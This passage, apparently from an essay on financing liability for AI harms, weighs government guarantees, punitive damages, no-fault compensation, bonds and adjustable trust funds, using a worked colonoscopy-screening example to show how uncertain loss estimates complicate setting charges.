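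The usual objection to a government guarantee is moral hazard, because developers and their insurers have less reason to prevent the largest losses if taxpayers bear them. Tran also questions whether a guarantee is fair. Governments may be justified in supporting vaccines or nuclear power because the public shares the benefits, but it is less clear why they should underwrite a private company's chatbot. A government could partly answer both objections by charging developers for the guarantee and making them pay a share of every loss, but it would need the same estimates that private investors lack to set the charge.

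Tran also uses a classification of risks by complexity and how long the response takes. Private insurance works best for simple harms with identifiable victims, and works poorly for complex ones that spread slowly. A missed tumour could be the first kind and a loss of skill across a profession is the second, so expecting one fund to handle both would be a mistake.

### Paying sooner, or without proof of fault

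Weil and colleagues also want courts to award larger punitive damages, beyond the victim's loss, for catastrophic risks that nobody can insure. If a firm causes a small accident that could easily have been a disaster, a court could make the firm pay for the risk of that disaster while it still has money. This would restore some of the incentive to be careful that insolvency removes. But courts can do this only if a smaller case reaches them early, and a slow harm may not produce one until most of the damage is done.

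*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary liability with two alternatives: immunity from lawsuits for companies that adopt safeguards such as outside audits, and compensation for victims regardless of fault. Immunity could be especially harsh on victims of delayed harm, who might lose their right to sue before learning that they had been injured. No-fault compensation would help victims who cannot prove carelessness years later, but not those who never connect their loss with an AI system. It also gives developers little reason to improve unless careless ones pay more into the compensation fund.

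### What setting money aside costs

Developers can object that they cannot invest money held in a safe fund. If a company expects a 15% return on its own projects and the fund earns 4%, holding £56 million aside costs it about £6 million in the first year. For a start-up, that could pay for a research team. But much of the higher return is a reward for risk, and if the company invests the money in itself, its future victims share that risk without sharing the profits.

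Fixed requirements burden small firms most. A £10 million bond would hardly matter to the largest developers, but it could keep a start-up out of the market. Boomhower's results from Texas suggest that some firms leave the market because they could never have paid for the damage they caused, in which case the rule is working as intended. But if only a few developers remain, more customers depend on the same models, so their losses become more closely linked. Requirements that rise with exposure would be fairer to a small firm with few users.

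The most serious objection to setting money aside is that the estimates are weak. In the colonoscopy example, the central estimate was £15 million for a million examinations, or £15 each, but different assumptions gave figures from £0.75 to £60. A £15 charge would raise 20 times the amount needed if the lowest figure were correct, and would cover only a quarter of the claims if the highest were. If regulators chose the highest figure, they might discourage hospitals from using a tool that finds more cancers than it causes doctors to miss.

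A fund can start with an estimated charge and correct it later. A regulator could collect £15 per examination in a trust outside the company, compare actual claims with the forecast each year, and adjust the charge for new examinations. It could return any surplus once most claims should have arrived. The trust would still run short if the first charge was much too low and the company failed early, so a bond or a shared pool would have to cover that period. For a harm like poor pension advice, where claims may take thirty years to arrive, the trust would have to hold the money for longer than most AI companies have existed.
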